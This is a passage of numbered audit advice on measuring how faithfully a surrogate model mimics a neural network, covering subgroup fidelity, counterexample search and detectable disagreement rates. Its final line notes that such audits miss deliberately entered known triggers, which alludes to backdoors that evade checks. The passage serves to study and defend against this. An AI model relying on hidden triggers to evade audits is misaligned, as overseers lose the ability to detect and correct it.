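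3. Report fidelity separately for each subgroup, along with the number of cases. Small groups give noisy figures. If a surrogate's true fidelity is 90 per cent in each of twenty groups, and the auditor tests 100 people from each, the worst group will typically score about 84 per cent by chance. A low score therefore needs confirmation on new cases. This check also can't reveal a rule about a group that nobody thought to separate.

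4. Search for disagreements as well as sampling them. Counterexample searches on automata found errors that random strings missed, and Chowdhury and colleagues show that automated search can also work on large language models. Anyone can rerun the network on a disagreement to confirm it. The number of disagreements found doesn't show how common they are, though, and a search that finds none may simply have had no clue to follow.

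5. State the smallest rate of disagreement that the audit could have detected, for each group as well as overall. If 3,000 random queries reveal no disagreement, the overall rate is probably below 0.1 per cent. But if only 30 of those queries came from a particular group, the rate within that group could still be nearly 10 per cent. Neither limit covers someone who enters a known trigger deliberately.
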